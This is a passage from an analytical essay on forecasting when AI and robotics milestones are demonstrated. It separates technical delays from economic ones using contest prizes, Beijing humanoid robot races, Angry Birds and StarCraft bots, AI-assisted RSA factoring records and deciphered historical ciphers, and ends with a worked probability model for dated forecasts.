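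The NVIDIA run used about 4,800 hours of high-end chip time. At an assumed $5 an hour, that is $24,000 for six problems, excluding training, one stage of which used more than a thousand chips at once. AIMO's regular contests, held on the programming competition website Kaggle, allow much less computing. Deleted User 968128's *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund* (2025), a forum post, puts the limit at a compressed model of roughly 120 billion parameters, compared with 550 billion for NVIDIA's models. The leading Kaggle entry had solved 38 of 50 problems by December 2025, and a team needed 47 to win the largest prize, about $1.6 million.

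Money and attention drew people in. The 2026 contest attracted over 4,000 teams and paid out more than $2.5 million, according to *Fields Model Day with AIMO Winners and Organisers* (Japan's National Institute of Informatics, 2026). In June the organisers tightened the rules further for a new contest. Entrants may start only from three families of "fully open" models, and experts grade their written proofs (AIMO Prize, 2026). Each tighter rule creates a new milestone with a later date, even though the mathematics is no harder.

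In the NVIDIA run, the system's own checkers and a separate panel of AI models both scored its answers at about 32 points, two more than the official graders gave. Both had given credit for flawed proofs on the same two problems. The gold threshold was 29, so the error did not change the medal, but a lab that grades its own work could easily announce a milestone it has narrowly missed.

The time limit also affected the score. Moshkov and colleagues let the system keep working past the 4.5 hours that contestants get. After almost eight and a half hours, it found a better answer to one of the two problems it had failed, but not to the other. Independent mathematicians gave the new answer four points out of seven, which would have raised the total to 33.

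#### ARC Prize

The ARC Prize rewards open programs that solve abstract puzzles on limited hardware. Its 2024 contest offered $600,000 for a score of 85% on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The best eligible entry scored about 54%. A month after the contest closed, OpenAI's o3 preview passed 85% on a similar set of hidden puzzles, in a run that cost $20,000 per task. The grand prize remained unclaimed because o3 was not open and far exceeded the computing limit.

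In terms of F(t, B), the prize measured feasibility at a much smaller budget than OpenAI did. The rate at which AI gets cheaper gives a rough estimate of how long after OpenAI's result the same score should become feasible at the prize's budget. The cheaper o3 run scored 76% at about $200 per task. If the contest's hardware allows about 20 cents per task, the cost has to fall 1,000-fold, which takes 2.7 years at Epoch AI's average rate of 13-fold a year. A forecaster would then expect a 76% score within the contest's limits in about August 2027, or somewhat later if open models lag behind closed ones.

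When a sponsor keeps replacing the test, nobody finds out when someone would have won the old prize. The organisers moved to harder puzzles in 2025 without waiting for anyone to win the old prize, and that year's winning entry solved about 24% of the new puzzles. For 2026 they switched to unfamiliar video games whose rules a program has to discover by playing. ARC Prize (2026) awarded its first $37,500 interim prize for these games after a deadline of 30 June. The winner, Tufa Labs, used a small open language model that plays by writing and running its own code.

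#### Finding software flaws

In August 2023, DARPA announced the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. Team Atlanta, a group led from the Georgia Institute of Technology, won $4 million in the final two years later. Together, the seven finalists found 54 of the 70 flaws the organisers had planted and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws the organisers had not planted. The average cost per task was about $152.

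Entrants found 37% of the planted flaws in the semi-final and 77% in the final a year later. The contest doesn't explain all of that improvement, because the teams built their systems on commercial language models that were getting better anyway. Companies also had their own reasons to look for flaws. In 2024, Google's Big Sleep project, which wasn't in the contest, found a real flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. The contest still had some influence on that work, since Google's researchers chose SQLite as a target after Team Atlanta found a flaw in it during the semi-final.

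### Beijing's robot races

The humanoid robot races in Beijing are the closest recent case to a neglected milestone that suddenly got a sponsor. Factories have little use for a robot that can run 21 kilometres, and hardly anyone had tried to build one before the city announced a race.

E-Town, a development zone in Beijing, held the first half-marathon for humanoid robots in April 2025. *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans* (Mukherjee, 2026) reports that only six of the 21 finished. All six took over two and a half hours, according to *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (China Today, 2026), and operators had to guide most of the robots throughout. The winner, Tiangong Ultra, took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds, an average of 7.9 km/h, which is slower than a keen amateur can run.

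A year later, over 100 teams entered. The winner, a robot from the phone maker Honor, finished in 50:26, averaging 25 km/h and beating the human record of 57:20 by 12%. It steered itself, although the rules let staff step in for a few kinds of problems. News reports call the robot Lightning, Flash or Shandian, its Chinese name, which means "lightning".

Jones (2026), in *Robot runners beat humans in Beijing half-marathon*, reports that a remote-controlled robot finished even sooner, in 48:19. The organisers multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2. This robot's adjusted time was about 57:59, so the self-steering robot won. A forecaster who had asked only for "the winning time" would have needed to know that rule.

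Reliability improved much less than speed. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Humanoid robot beats human half marathon record in China race* that 47 of 102 teams finished, or 46%, up from 29% the year before. Many robots fell, broke down or withdrew. The larger field probably included more beginners, which would hide some of the improvement.

Robots broke the track records in August 2026, at the second World Humanoid Robot Games. *Androids Shatter Human Records at Second Humanoid Robots Olympics in Beijing* (Yicai Global, 2026) gives the new times over 400 and 1,500 metres, and *Games close, China's humanoid robots race on* (Zhang, Tao and Sun, 2026) gives the old 400-metre record.

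| Distance | Best robot in 2025 | Best robot in 2026 | Human record | Robots' gain in speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-marathon | 2:40:42 | 50:26 | 57:20 | 3.2-fold |
| 1,500 metres | 6:34 | 2:21.64 | 3:26 | 2.8-fold |
| 400 metres | 1:28.03 | 38.15 seconds | 43.03 seconds | 2.3-fold |

A Tiangong robot ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds on the opening day, compared with Usain Bolt's 9.58. Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s as humanoid robot games close* (2026) reports that another won the final four days later in 8.64. Engineers can't redesign a robot in four days, so most of that 8% improvement must have come from tuning and a willingness to push the machines harder. Xinhua's *Programmed to win, built to push the limits* (2026) describes how the robots collapsed one after another beyond the finish line and some were carried away on stretchers.

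These robots are fast on a clear track but much slower over obstacles. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Day 3 of World Humanoid Robot Games highlights speed, agility, stability*, report a best time of 4:11.44 in the 400-metre obstacle race. That is more than six times as long as the flat race took, even though the obstacle races were among the few events that did not require full autonomy.

#### The forecast from 2016

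AI Impacts' 2016 expert survey asked when a bipedal robot would beat the fastest human runners in a 5 km race through city streets. One group estimated how long it would take to reach fixed probabilities, and the median answers were five years for a 10% chance, ten for 50% and 20 for 90%. The other group estimated the probability by fixed dates, and the median answers were 30% within ten years and 70% within 20.

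Nobody has held exactly that race. In Beijing the robots ran behind barriers, over a longer distance, and were compared with a record rather than racing the fastest humans. But Honor's robot averaged 2 minutes and 23 seconds per kilometre over the half-marathon. At that pace it would cover 5 km in 11:57, faster than the road record of 12:49 that the Ethiopian runner Berihu Aregawi set in 2021. The milestone was clearly within reach by April 2026, a little under ten years after the survey.

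The milestone was probably already feasible, or very nearly so, in April 2025, when robots were falling over at the first race and the fastest averaged 7.9 km/h. Caixin's *Chinese-Built Robot Wins Beijing Half-Marathon* (2026) reports that Honor's robot team was about a year old and had run 40,000 tests over 3,000 km in that time. Honor is a large company but not one of the world's best-resourced AI labs, and it went from a new team to a record in about the time that the survey's definition allows.

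The ten-year median was thus only slightly late, and the group that gave 30% was too pessimistic. One event can't show much about either group's judgement, since events with a 30% chance happen fairly often. The more useful lesson is that the best public result spectators could see in 2025 was nearly three times too slow to match the human record, yet a serious attempt closed the gap within a year.

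#### How much was the race?

Honor's competitors and suppliers mostly credit the hardware. In Caixin's report, the head of BridgeDP Robotics, which develops motion systems for robots, attributes the win to hardware engineering and investment rather than any breakthrough. Yicai Global's *Honor's Robot Smashes Human Record at World's Second Half-Marathon for Androids* (2026) describes joint motors with a peak torque of 400 newton-metres and a pump that moves over four litres of coolant per minute. Overheating had been one of the main problems, because motors packed into a knee or a hip get very hot over 21 km.

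Companies also needed a reason to use better motors for racing. Honor may have wanted publicity for its new robot business. In T3's *Honor used phone tech to build a record-breaking robot*, Du Xiaodi, an engineer on the team, concedes that running faster may not seem meaningful, but expects the work on cooling and structural reliability to carry over to industrial robots. Investors had come to watch the first race. One told Xu and colleagues that race times "bring attention, but they don't determine valuation", so the financial reward was probably real but modest.

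The effects of state support and the contest are hard to separate, because the same local government provides both. China Today reports that E-Town has attracted over 300 robotics companies, supports them with special policies, and in January 2026 opened a testing and production centre that can assemble up to 5,000 robots a year. *Robots outrun humans at Beijing half marathon* (Yang and Li, 2026) describes a plan for Beijing to achieve more than 100 technical breakthroughs by 2027. Chinese companies shipped about 14,000 of the 17,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in 2025, and many of those companies would have bought better motors even without a race.

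A rough calculation can separate the second race's effect from the existing trend. Tiangong Ultra's top speed had already doubled from 6 km/h before the first race, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *World's First Humanoid Robot Half Marathon Kicks off in Beijing* (2025). If that doubling took a year, and average speeds had kept doubling every year without another race, robots would have gone from 7.9 km/h in April 2025 to the human record pace of 22 km/h in about October 2026. On this estimate, the second race brought the capability forward by about six months.

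The estimate could be wrong in either direction. The contest may have partly caused the earlier doubling, since Tiangong's team was already preparing for the first race. On the other hand, robots made for factories might never have become fast runners. An investor at the August games told Yicai Global that machines built and heavily optimised for a competition tend to do better in it.

Tiangong finished the 2026 half-marathon in 1 hour and 15 minutes, less than half its time from the year before, after its developers upgraded its hardware and software. Without Honor and the other newcomers, that might have been the best robot time, still about 18 minutes slower than the human record. A forecaster who had followed only the existing teams would have missed Honor.

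The race affected when the record was demonstrated more than when it became feasible. Without the race, a company might have had robots capable of the record by late 2026 or 2027 but no reason to close a road and hire timekeepers to prove it.

### What economists have found

In *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2012) studied the annual shows held by the Royal Agricultural Society of England from 1839 to 1939, where inventors competed for medals and money with ploughs, steam engines and other farm machinery. They matched the prizes on offer in each category with the number of entries and with patents in the same field. This comes closer to showing what would have happened without a prize, which historical case studies can't do.

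The prizes attracted many more entrants and also seem to have improved the quality of patents filed around the same time. Inventors moving from one kind of machine to another could not account for the increase. Medals mattered more than money because a gold medal from the Society was a good advertisement to farmers, who would buy from the winner for years.

The most useful part of the study for a forecaster is how the Society chose its categories. For part of the period it followed a strict rotation, so each kind of machine came up in turn, regardless of what was fashionable that year. The effect on patents was especially clear under the rotation, which makes it much less likely that the Society was picking fields in which inventors were about to succeed anyway.

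However, all of these machines had potential buyers, so a medal for a plough could lead to sales in a way that a medal for winning at a catapult game would not. The results support the general claim that prizes and prestige attract effort, but they probably overstate how much effort a medal alone would attract to a milestone with no market.

In *Grand Innovation Prizes*, Murray, Stern and colleagues (2012) studied the Progressive Automotive XPRIZE, which offered $10 million for practical cars that could travel the equivalent of 100 miles on a gallon of petrol. They observed the contest, interviewed people involved and surveyed the teams, then compared their findings with economic theory and with what policymakers say about prizes.

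The car contest was much more complicated than the prizes theorists tend to describe, which reward hitting a single clear target and often substitute for a patent. The organisers had to define criteria for fuel use, safety, emissions, range and whether a company could realistically manufacture the car. The money was only one of the teams' motives, and they did not have to give up their patents to win it. Running the contest fairly took a great deal of work that theorists had mostly ignored.

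AI contests have the same problems. The Beijing organisers had to decide how much of an advantage remote control gives, and AIMO has to decide what counts as open. These choices can move the date of a win by months or years. Meeting all the conditions also doesn't guarantee customers. Edison2 won half the prize money in the car contest with a very light four-seater but never put it into production.

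### How sponsors choose their goals

Sponsors don't want the embarrassment of an unclaimed prize, so they pick goals that already look nearly possible. A list of past prizes therefore makes goals in general look more reachable than they are.

Suppose there are 100 neglected milestones. A prize would have a 70% chance of producing a winner within five years for 20 of them, and a 5% chance for the other 80. A sponsor who picked at random would succeed 18% of the time. A well-advised sponsor might fund 15 from the easier group and five from the harder one, and would succeed 54% of the time. A forecaster who applied that 54% to a milestone no sponsor has chosen would be at least three times too optimistic.

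Surviving records make the problem worse, since people remember Lindbergh's flight across the Atlantic and forget the prizes that nobody won. Sponsors also choose visually impressive goals. The milestones most likely to be neglected are dull, and there is little evidence about how money affects progress on them.

An unclaimed prize needs just as much care to interpret. The Google Lunar purse was too small for the job, the ARC rules were much stricter than the score suggests, and the first DARPA race came too soon. As with a failed pilot, how strongly the result counts against feasibility depends on how likely success would have been if the goal was feasible. Suppose a milestone has a 50% chance of being feasible, and nobody wins the prize for it. If a generous prize with simple rules had an 80% chance of producing a winner for a feasible milestone, the chance that the milestone is feasible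 falls to 17%. If a small prize with awkward rules had a 20% chance, it falls only to 44%.

The number of entries gives some indication of effort long before the deadline. When a prize attracts only two teams, as the genomics one did, either the prize money is too small to matter or the likely winners would rather work on something else. A fivefold rise in entries in a year, as happened in Beijing, means that serious attempts are probably under way and that last year's winning result is a poor guide to the next one.

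## Milestones that came late or never, and how to tell why

An overdue milestone may be harder than forecasters thought, or nobody may have wanted to pay for it. The delay is *technical* if a serious attempt would have failed, and *economic* if a serious attempt would probably have succeeded. Four tests help to tell which:

- *Comparison.* Did equally hard tasks fall earlier when somebody had a reason to pay for them?
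- *Payment.* Did the milestone fall soon after somebody paid for an attempt?
- *Ingredients.* Did the necessary methods, data and hardware already exist during the delay?
- *Effort.* Were past attempts too small for their failure to mean much?

The more of these tests a milestone passes, the more likely it is that the delay was economic, but some tests are stronger than others. The payment test is the closest to an experiment. In Beijing, for example, robots beat the human half-marathon record a year after the city's first race. The ingredients test is the easiest to misjudge, because the parts of a successful system look obvious in hindsight. The effort test can only give a reason to discount old failures as evidence against feasibility, because the failure of a small attempt doesn't show that a large one would work.

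In the five cases below, the tests give these results:

| Case | Comparison | Payment | Ingredients | Effort | Cause of the delay | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds | Probably yes | Nobody has paid | Yes, from about 2020 | Yes | Mostly economic | Moderate |
| StarCraft II | Partly | Nobody has paid since 2019 | Mostly | No | Unclear in 2019, probably economic since | Low |
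| RSA factoring records | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Economic | High |
| Historical ciphers | Yes | Yes | Partly | Probably yes | Some of each | Moderate |
| Supersonic passenger flight | Yes | Nobody has paid enough since 2003 | Yes | Does not apply | Economic | Very high |

### Angry Birds

Small teams have tried to build an Angry Birds champion since the yearly AIBIRDS contest began in 2012. Renz states in *AIBIRDS* that the contest's goal is a program that plays at least as well as the best humans. A lack of attempts therefore doesn't fully explain the missed forecast.

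In each round of the AIBIRDS contest, a program sees only screenshots and has 30 minutes to solve eight new levels. The best programs then play against people at the host conference. Stephenson, Renz and colleagues (2018) report in *The 2017 AIBIRDS Competition* that half of the human players beat the best program in 2013, a third in 2014, and about an eighth in 2015 and 2016. If that trend had continued, a program would soon have beaten everyone who played at the conference, though conference visitors are not the world's best players.

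The organisers then made the levels much harder. In 2017, 44 of the 45 human players beat all four programs. The best human scored 178,290 points and the best program 73,540. On one level of the main contest, the player had to knock out wooden supports with the first bird so that falling stones would expose a pig to the second bird. People could easily see this, but no program solved the level, because most programs chose each shot without considering the next one.

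#### How hard the teams tried

Most of these attempts were tiny. Teams in the first contest had five weeks to write a program, according to The Leader's *In the wild world of Angry Birds man triumphs over machine*. A team of students finished second in 2018, according to the University of Bamberg's *BamBirds Flying High*. The contest computers had four gigabytes of memory until 2017, when the organisers doubled it because one program needed more.

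The organisers also gave every team a starter program that fires each bird at a randomly chosen pig. This program outscored six of the ten 2017 entries, including the contest's runner-up, on 42 levels from the original game that the teams could practise on. The 2017 winner won again in 2018, and in that year's quarter-final it scored 25% more than its own updated version. This suggests that the field isn't getting much investment.

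Deep-learning programs did no better. One scored zero in 2017 because it had learned the practice levels too closely to cope with new ones. *Deep Q-Network for Angry Birds* (2019) describes a stronger program that solved three of eight new levels in the 2018 quarter-final and finished sixth. In its developers' own test on levels from the original game, it lost to three of four human volunteers. *Angry AI Birds* (2022) quotes the contest's website, which in December 2022 still reported that no deep-learning program had reached the semi-final and no program came close to good human players. No leading lab appears to have entered, and nobody seems to have published a serious attempt with a current general model.

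#### What ten years of small failures show

One small failure is weak evidence, but several can add up. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that the milestone has been feasible for a leading lab during the last five contests. Suppose also that, if it has, each contest had a 10% chance of producing a winner. Five failures then lower the forecaster's estimate from 70% to 58%. This calculation assumes the contests were independent, but they weren't, because many of the same teams returned with similar programs. If all five failed for the same reason, together they count for little more than one failure, which would lower the estimate only to 68%.

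The comparison test mostly favours an economic explanation. By 2019, well-funded labs had programs that played Go, Atari games and StarCraft II at or above the level of strong humans. But an Angry Birds program, unlike a Go program, can't create endless practice by playing against itself. It needs a large supply of varied levels, and the original game has few. A lab could have solved this with the level generators that the organisers had been collecting in a second contest since 2016.

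The programs were also bad at predicting what a shot would do. Several of them simulated the falling blocks, but their simulations did not match the game's physics, so they sometimes chose absurd shots. In late 2019 DeepMind described MuZero, which learned to predict the consequences of its moves in Go and Atari games without being given the rules. A lab that combined this method with thousands of generated levels would have had a good chance of reaching the milestone in about 2020.

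The median respondent in the 2016 survey gave a 90% chance of success within six years, so success in 2020 would have fallen within that period. Stephenson and colleagues were less optimistic at the time. They reported the survey's median forecast as three years and called it a severe underestimate of the difficulty, though a year later Renz, Ge and colleagues asked in *AI meets Angry Birds* (2019) whether AI could surpass humans that year. The organisers knew the game better than any survey respondent, but the teams they had watched struggle with it were small.

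Without a payment test, confidence in the economic explanation can be moderate at most. A cheap pilot with a current model could show that the milestone is feasible now, but not that it was feasible in 2020.

### StarCraft II

StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game in which players build armies and see only part of the map. In December 2018, DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat two professional players, each 5–0. One of them, Grzegorz Komincz, then won a live game against a version that had to move its view around the map, as a human does. In October 2019, DeepMind reported in *Nature* that a new version, with limits on how fast it could act, ranked above 99.8% of active players on the game's European server. DeepMind then moved on to other work. AlphaStar had not beaten the world's best players in a proper match, so Levermore eventually marked the survey's StarCraft milestone as unmet.

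One explanation is that DeepMind already had most of what it wanted, including two major scientific results and plenty of publicity. Another year of work would mainly have moved AlphaStar from extremely good to best. DeepMind also created some of the remaining gap by choosing to restrict AlphaStar's speed, because a program that wins by clicking faster than any human is not very interesting. A less restricted version might have beaten anyone.

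The other explanation is that getting from the top 0.2% of players to the level of the best professionals was hard. On a server with 100,000 ranked players, the top 0.2% is 200 people, and the best professionals beat most of them easily. AlphaStar had started by imitating nearly a million human games and could react badly to unusual tactics. Komincz won the live game partly by repeatedly threatening AlphaStar's base with a small force, which made its whole army turn back each time. DeepMind could also see how fast AlphaStar was still improving, and a lab is more likely to stop when progress slows.

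DeepMind's decision to stop is weak evidence for either explanation. Suppose another six months would have cost $10 million and DeepMind valued a win over the world champion at $15 million. It would have stopped if it thought its chance of success was below 67%. An outsider who knows only that it stopped can't tell whether it put that chance at 60% or 5%.

The closest comparison is Dota 2, another complicated real-time game. In April 2019, OpenAI's program beat the reigning world champions two games to none after ten months of training. OpenAI allowed only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters, which made the game easier, but the result still suggests that a large enough effort could have reached the milestone in StarCraft.

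AlphaStar was a serious attempt, which makes this case very different from Angry Birds. DeepMind trained 12 programs against each other for 44 days on hundreds of specialised chips. A failure at that scale is evidence against feasibility in 2019, but only weak evidence, because DeepMind never played and lost a final match.

The years since 2019 are easier to explain. Chips have improved a great deal and DeepMind published its method, but no large company seems to have returned to the game. Hobbyists and academics still hold contests, mostly for the original StarCraft. *tournament history*, one program's record of results, lists 13 entrants at a leading annual contest in October 2020 and 11 in October 2025. A lab that was one good year short of the milestone in 2019 could very probably have reached it by now, but nobody outside DeepMind knows whether DeepMind was that close.

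### RSA factoring records

Factoring a number means finding the primes that multiply to give it. RSA, a widely used encryption system, is secure only because this is extremely hard for large numbers. In 1991 the company behind RSA published a list of challenge numbers for researchers to factor. The record stayed at 829 bits from February 2020 until September 2026, when two people broke it within 16 days.

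| Number | Size | Factored | Computing used | Estimated cost with 2020 methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-250 | 829 bits | February 2020 | 2,700 core-years on ordinary processors | $0.7 million |
| RSA-260 | 862 bits | 3 September 2026 | 13.5 GPU-years | $2.1 million |
| RSA-896 | 896 bits | 19 September 2026 | 30 GPU-years | $5 million |

The last column assumes that each processor core costs three cents per hour. The RSA-260 figure uses an estimate from Emmanuel Thomé, who helped factor RSA-250, that RSA-260 should take about three times as much computing as RSA-250 (Scientific American, *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*). The RSA-896 figure uses the standard formula for the method's running time, which gives about seven times as much.

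A few million dollars is a small sum for a leading lab, so both records were probably feasible in 2020 without help from AI. Thomé called RSA-260 "certainly feasible", though "not exactly low-hanging fruit".

Few people had a reason to factor RSA-896. RSA Laboratories once offered $75,000 for it but withdrew its prizes in 2007. Academics want new records because they help to decide how long encryption keys should be, as Nadia Heninger, a member of the team that set the 2020 record, explained to SciTechDaily. But her team had already set two records within three months, the second of which needed tens of thousands of machines, according to Schneier on Security's *RSA-250 Factored* (2020). They would have learned little from a third that took three times as much computing.

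#### What changed in 2026

Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, broke the factoring record with RSA-260 without a new algorithm. kjfriedo summarises Lu's account in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. Lu started from CADO-NFS, the free software that the 2020 team had used, and moved the heaviest calculations to GPUs. Cognition's coding agent, Devin, helped write and speed up the GPU code, tune the settings and organise the runs. This made the most expensive stage about ten times cheaper than with the best publicly known method, and the main calculation took about two weeks.

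Lu put the computing at $414,000 at market prices, but Cognition paid much less, because the work ran on GPUs that would otherwise have sat idle. The electricity to run them would have cost about $12,000, assuming one kilowatt per GPU, including cooling, and ten cents per kilowatt-hour. The agents had reduced the other main cost, the time of engineers who could rewrite the software.

The second record followed almost at once. Stephen Weis of Anthropic announced in *RSA-896* (2026) that he had factored that number with Claude. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) explains that Weis also used Claude to adapt existing software for GPUs, and that the run took ten days. The run must therefore have begun around 9 September, the day Lu published the technical details. If Lu's announcement on 3 September prompted the attempt, Weis had less than a week to prepare. *Is RSA broken?* reports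 that Lu also factored RSA-270, which is one bit shorter than RSA-896, in November.

All four tests favour an economic explanation here. Companies had been moving profitable calculations to GPUs for more than ten years. The record fell within weeks of somebody committing the machines, the algorithm and software already existed, and no large team seems to have tried and failed in between. Without the agents, Lu might not have bothered and the record might not have fallen when it did, but breaking it was feasible without them.

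### Historical ciphers

Archives contain many letters in old codes that nobody has been able to read. In the autumn of 2026, people used general AI models to decipher dozens of them. AFP's *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) reports that the engineer Carter Church used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September.

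Codebreakers had solved famous ciphers earlier. In 2020 three amateurs solved a message the Zodiac Killer had sent to a San Francisco newspaper in 1969. Their software tried huge numbers of possible arrangements. In 2023 Tomokiyo and two colleagues deciphered more than 50 letters by Mary, Queen of Scots. Both results made headlines around the world, whereas a routine letter to a general might interest only a few historians. Specialists probably never spent more than a few evenings on many of the items on the list.

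By 2026, trying to solve these ciphers took so little effort that almost any reward was enough, though still nobody was offering a large sum. Someone who would once have needed to know French, eighteenth-century spelling and code-breaking software could now hand the whole problem to a model and come back a few hours later.

The ingredients test is less clear here than for RSA. Software for breaking ciphers existed, but somebody still had to guess the type of cipher, cope with copying errors and recognise half-decoded words in an old language. GPT-6 Astra was on sale by about the time the wave began, and it may have been able to do things its predecessors could not.

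### How a backlog clears

Suppose AI becomes able to solve five more ciphers on a list each year, but nobody tries any of them for six years. Then somebody solves one, the news spreads, and within a month people have solved 30. On a graph of solved ciphers, this would look like a huge jump in AI's ability, even though that ability had improved steadily.

The RSA records show something similar. The record rose from 768 bits in December 2009 to 829 in February 2020, about six bits a year. At that rate it would have reached about 868 bits by September 2026. Lu's 862 bits only brought the record back to the old trend, after six years in which nobody had kept pace with it. Weis's 896 was about 28 bits, or nearly five years, ahead of the trend.

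A sudden wave doesn't prove there was a backlog, though. If 30 ciphers all need the same skill, a new model that has it can solve all 30 in its first week, even though none was feasible for AI before. A forecaster can distinguish the two explanations by giving the solved ciphers to older models. This test is fairly clean because the older models' training ended before anyone published the solutions. At an assumed $20 per attempt, testing two older models on 40 ciphers would cost $1,600. If a model from 2025 can solve half of them, about half of the wave was backlog.

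A fair test of the older model includes the instructions and tools that people used in 2026, because models can give up too early. When Anthropic researchers used Claude Mythos to find flaws in a digital signature scheme and in a weakened version of the AES cipher, they complained in their prompts that models assume such problems are impossible and so don't try. Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) reproduces the prompts, which are mostly instructions to keep going and aim for something worth publishing. If someone asks an older model only once and it explains why the cipher is unbreakable, they haven't shown that the model couldn't break it.

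Human engineers could have moved the software to GPUs years earlier, so the RSA records were feasible regardless of what the models of the time could do. For these records, the same experiment would answer the narrower question of whether an agent from 2024 or 2025 could have helped as much as Devin did. The answer is still unknown, and the software needed for the test is free for anyone who wants to run it.

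### A capability that lapsed

Concorde carried paying passengers at twice the speed of sound from January 1976 to October 2003. No airline has flown passengers faster than sound since. If Concorde had never existed, the absence of supersonic airliners might look like good evidence that they are impossible.

Air forces kept flying supersonic aircraft because governments were willing to pay for them. Airlines had far less reason to fly them, because Concorde burned a lot of fuel to carry about 100 people and its sonic boom kept it from flying at full speed over most land. The British and French governments had paid to develop it, and only 14 entered airline service. A fatal crash in 2000, weak demand after the attacks of September 2001 and rising maintenance costs ended its flights.

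A feasible milestone can also become infeasible. Nobody could put a supersonic airliner into service within a year today, because the factories have closed and the engineers have retired. The American company Boom, founded in 2014, took more than ten years to fly a small supersonic test aircraft, which carried no passengers. A forecaster who defines "feasible" as achievable within a year would therefore be wrong to list supersonic airliners in 2026 as "feasible since 1976".

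Software is easier to preserve than a factory, so AI capabilities should be lost less often than manufacturing capabilities and recovered more quickly. But they can still disappear from public view, as when IBM retired Deep Blue and OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 before Jones and Bergen could test it in longer conversations. A forecasting question that requires repeating an old result needs a separate estimate of who would pay for it.

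### The objection that incentives explain everything

A critic can object that the four tests still let forecasters blame every missed forecast on a lack of funding, because a determined forecaster can pass all of them. The forecaster can always find a task of roughly equal difficulty that was solved earlier and say that a failed attempt should have been larger, and the ingredients of a future system nearly always exist in some form. The examples are also selective. The RSA records and the ciphers make neglect look like a common cause of delay, but they are well known because somebody eventually succeeded. People who collect examples of neglected milestones are less likely to include cases where a sponsor paid and the team failed.

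The critic can go further and deny that technical and economic causes differ at all. A hard task needs more people, computing and time, all of which cost money, so almost any delay can be blamed on too small a budget.

Much of this is correct, and it applies to the Angry Birds verdict above, which nothing in the contest so far could have shown to be wrong. The last point is easy to answer by stating a budget and a deadline. The claim "A leading lab could do it in a year for $50 million" can be false even if a trillion dollars would be enough.

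The tests can also show that a delay had a technical cause. Laundry folding took longer than the same 2016 survey predicted, although the Japanese company Seven Dreamers had raised tens of millions of dollars for a laundry-folding machine. The machine took minutes to fold a single shirt, and the company went bankrupt in 2019. A large, funded attempt had failed, so the delay was technical at least until then.

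The best protection is to write the tests down before anyone knows the outcome. RSA-1024, a challenge number of 1,024 bits, is a good candidate because nobody has publicly factored it. *Is RSA broken?* estimates that it would take about 30 times as much work as RSA-896, or 900 GPU-years. At the price Lu used, that is about $28 million. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reports Weis's view that many organisations with large GPU fleets could now break keys of this size. A forecaster who agrees could write down the following:

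| Test | What the forecaster commits to in advance |
|---|---|
| Comparison | AI companies already spend more than $28 million on single training runs, so the computing is available to anyone who values the result enough. |
| Payment | If somebody commits 1,500 GPU-years to RSA-1024, there is a 90% chance that they factor it within a year. |
| Ingredients | The attempt may use the algorithm and GPU software of 2026, with ordinary engineering improvements but no new mathematics. |
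| Effort | A failed attempt counts in full if it uses at least 1,500 GPU-years and includes someone who worked on an earlier record. |

The forecast could easily be wrong, because the estimate of 900 GPU-years ignores limits on memory and on how fast GPUs can exchange data, and the final stage of the calculation depends heavily on both. If a large enough attempt fails, the forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.81 on that question and can't excuse the miss by saying the attempt was too small.

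One forecast is little evidence for judging a forecaster, so anyone who often explains delays by incentives should make conditional forecasts for a whole list of milestones. Suppose the list has ten, each with an 80% chance of being reached within 18 months of a properly funded attempt. If sponsors fund two of them and both attempts fail, that result had only a 4% chance by the forecaster's own numbers, assuming the two are independent. The other eight forecasts are void, and the forecaster gets no credit for them.

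## Combining the estimates into a dated forecast

A dated forecast of a demonstration needs three estimates. The first is the chance that the milestone becomes feasible in each coming year. The second is the *attempt share*, q, the probability that anyone will ever make a serious attempt and show the result once the milestone is feasible. The third is the demonstration lag, assuming somebody eventually shows the result.

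With probability q, the demonstration date is the feasible date plus the lag. With probability 1 − q, no demonstration ever comes. The chance of a demonstration by the end of year t is therefore

P(demonstrated by t) = q × Σ P(feasible in year s) × P(lag ≤ t − s)

The Σ adds one term for each year s up to t. Each term is the chance that the milestone becomes feasible in year s, multiplied by the chance that the lag is at most t − s years. The sum is the probability that the milestone is demonstrated by year t, assuming somebody eventually demonstrates it. Multiplying by q accounts for the chance that nobody ever does.

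### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster thinks that a piano-tuning robot will become feasible in 2027 with a probability of 30%, in 2028 with 25% and in 2029 with 15%. The other 30% is for later years or never. If somebody does demonstrate the robot, there is a 50% chance that it happens in the year it becomes feasible, a 30% chance that it takes one more year and a 20% chance that it takes two. The attempt share is 0.6. The calculation for the end of 2029 is:

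| Feasible in | Chance | Longest lag that fits | Chance that the lag fits | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 30% | Two years | 100% | 30% |
| 2028 | 25% | One year | 80% | 20% |
| 2029 | 15% | None | 50% | 7.5% |
| Total | 70% | | | 57.5% |

Multiplying 57.5% by 0.6 gives 34.5%. So the forecaster should give the robot a 70% chance of being feasible by the end of 2029 but only about half that chance of having tuned a piano in public by then.

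A large prize might raise q to 0.95. With the same lags, the forecasts become:

| By the end of | Feasible | Demonstrated, q = 0.6 | Demonstrated, q = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 30% | 9% | 14% |
| 2028 | 55% | 21.9% | 34.7% |
| 2029 | 70% | 34.5% | 54.6% |

A prize would probably shorten the lags too. If 80% of demonstrations came in the first year, 15% in the second and 5% in the third, the last figure would rise from 54.6% to 62.5%.

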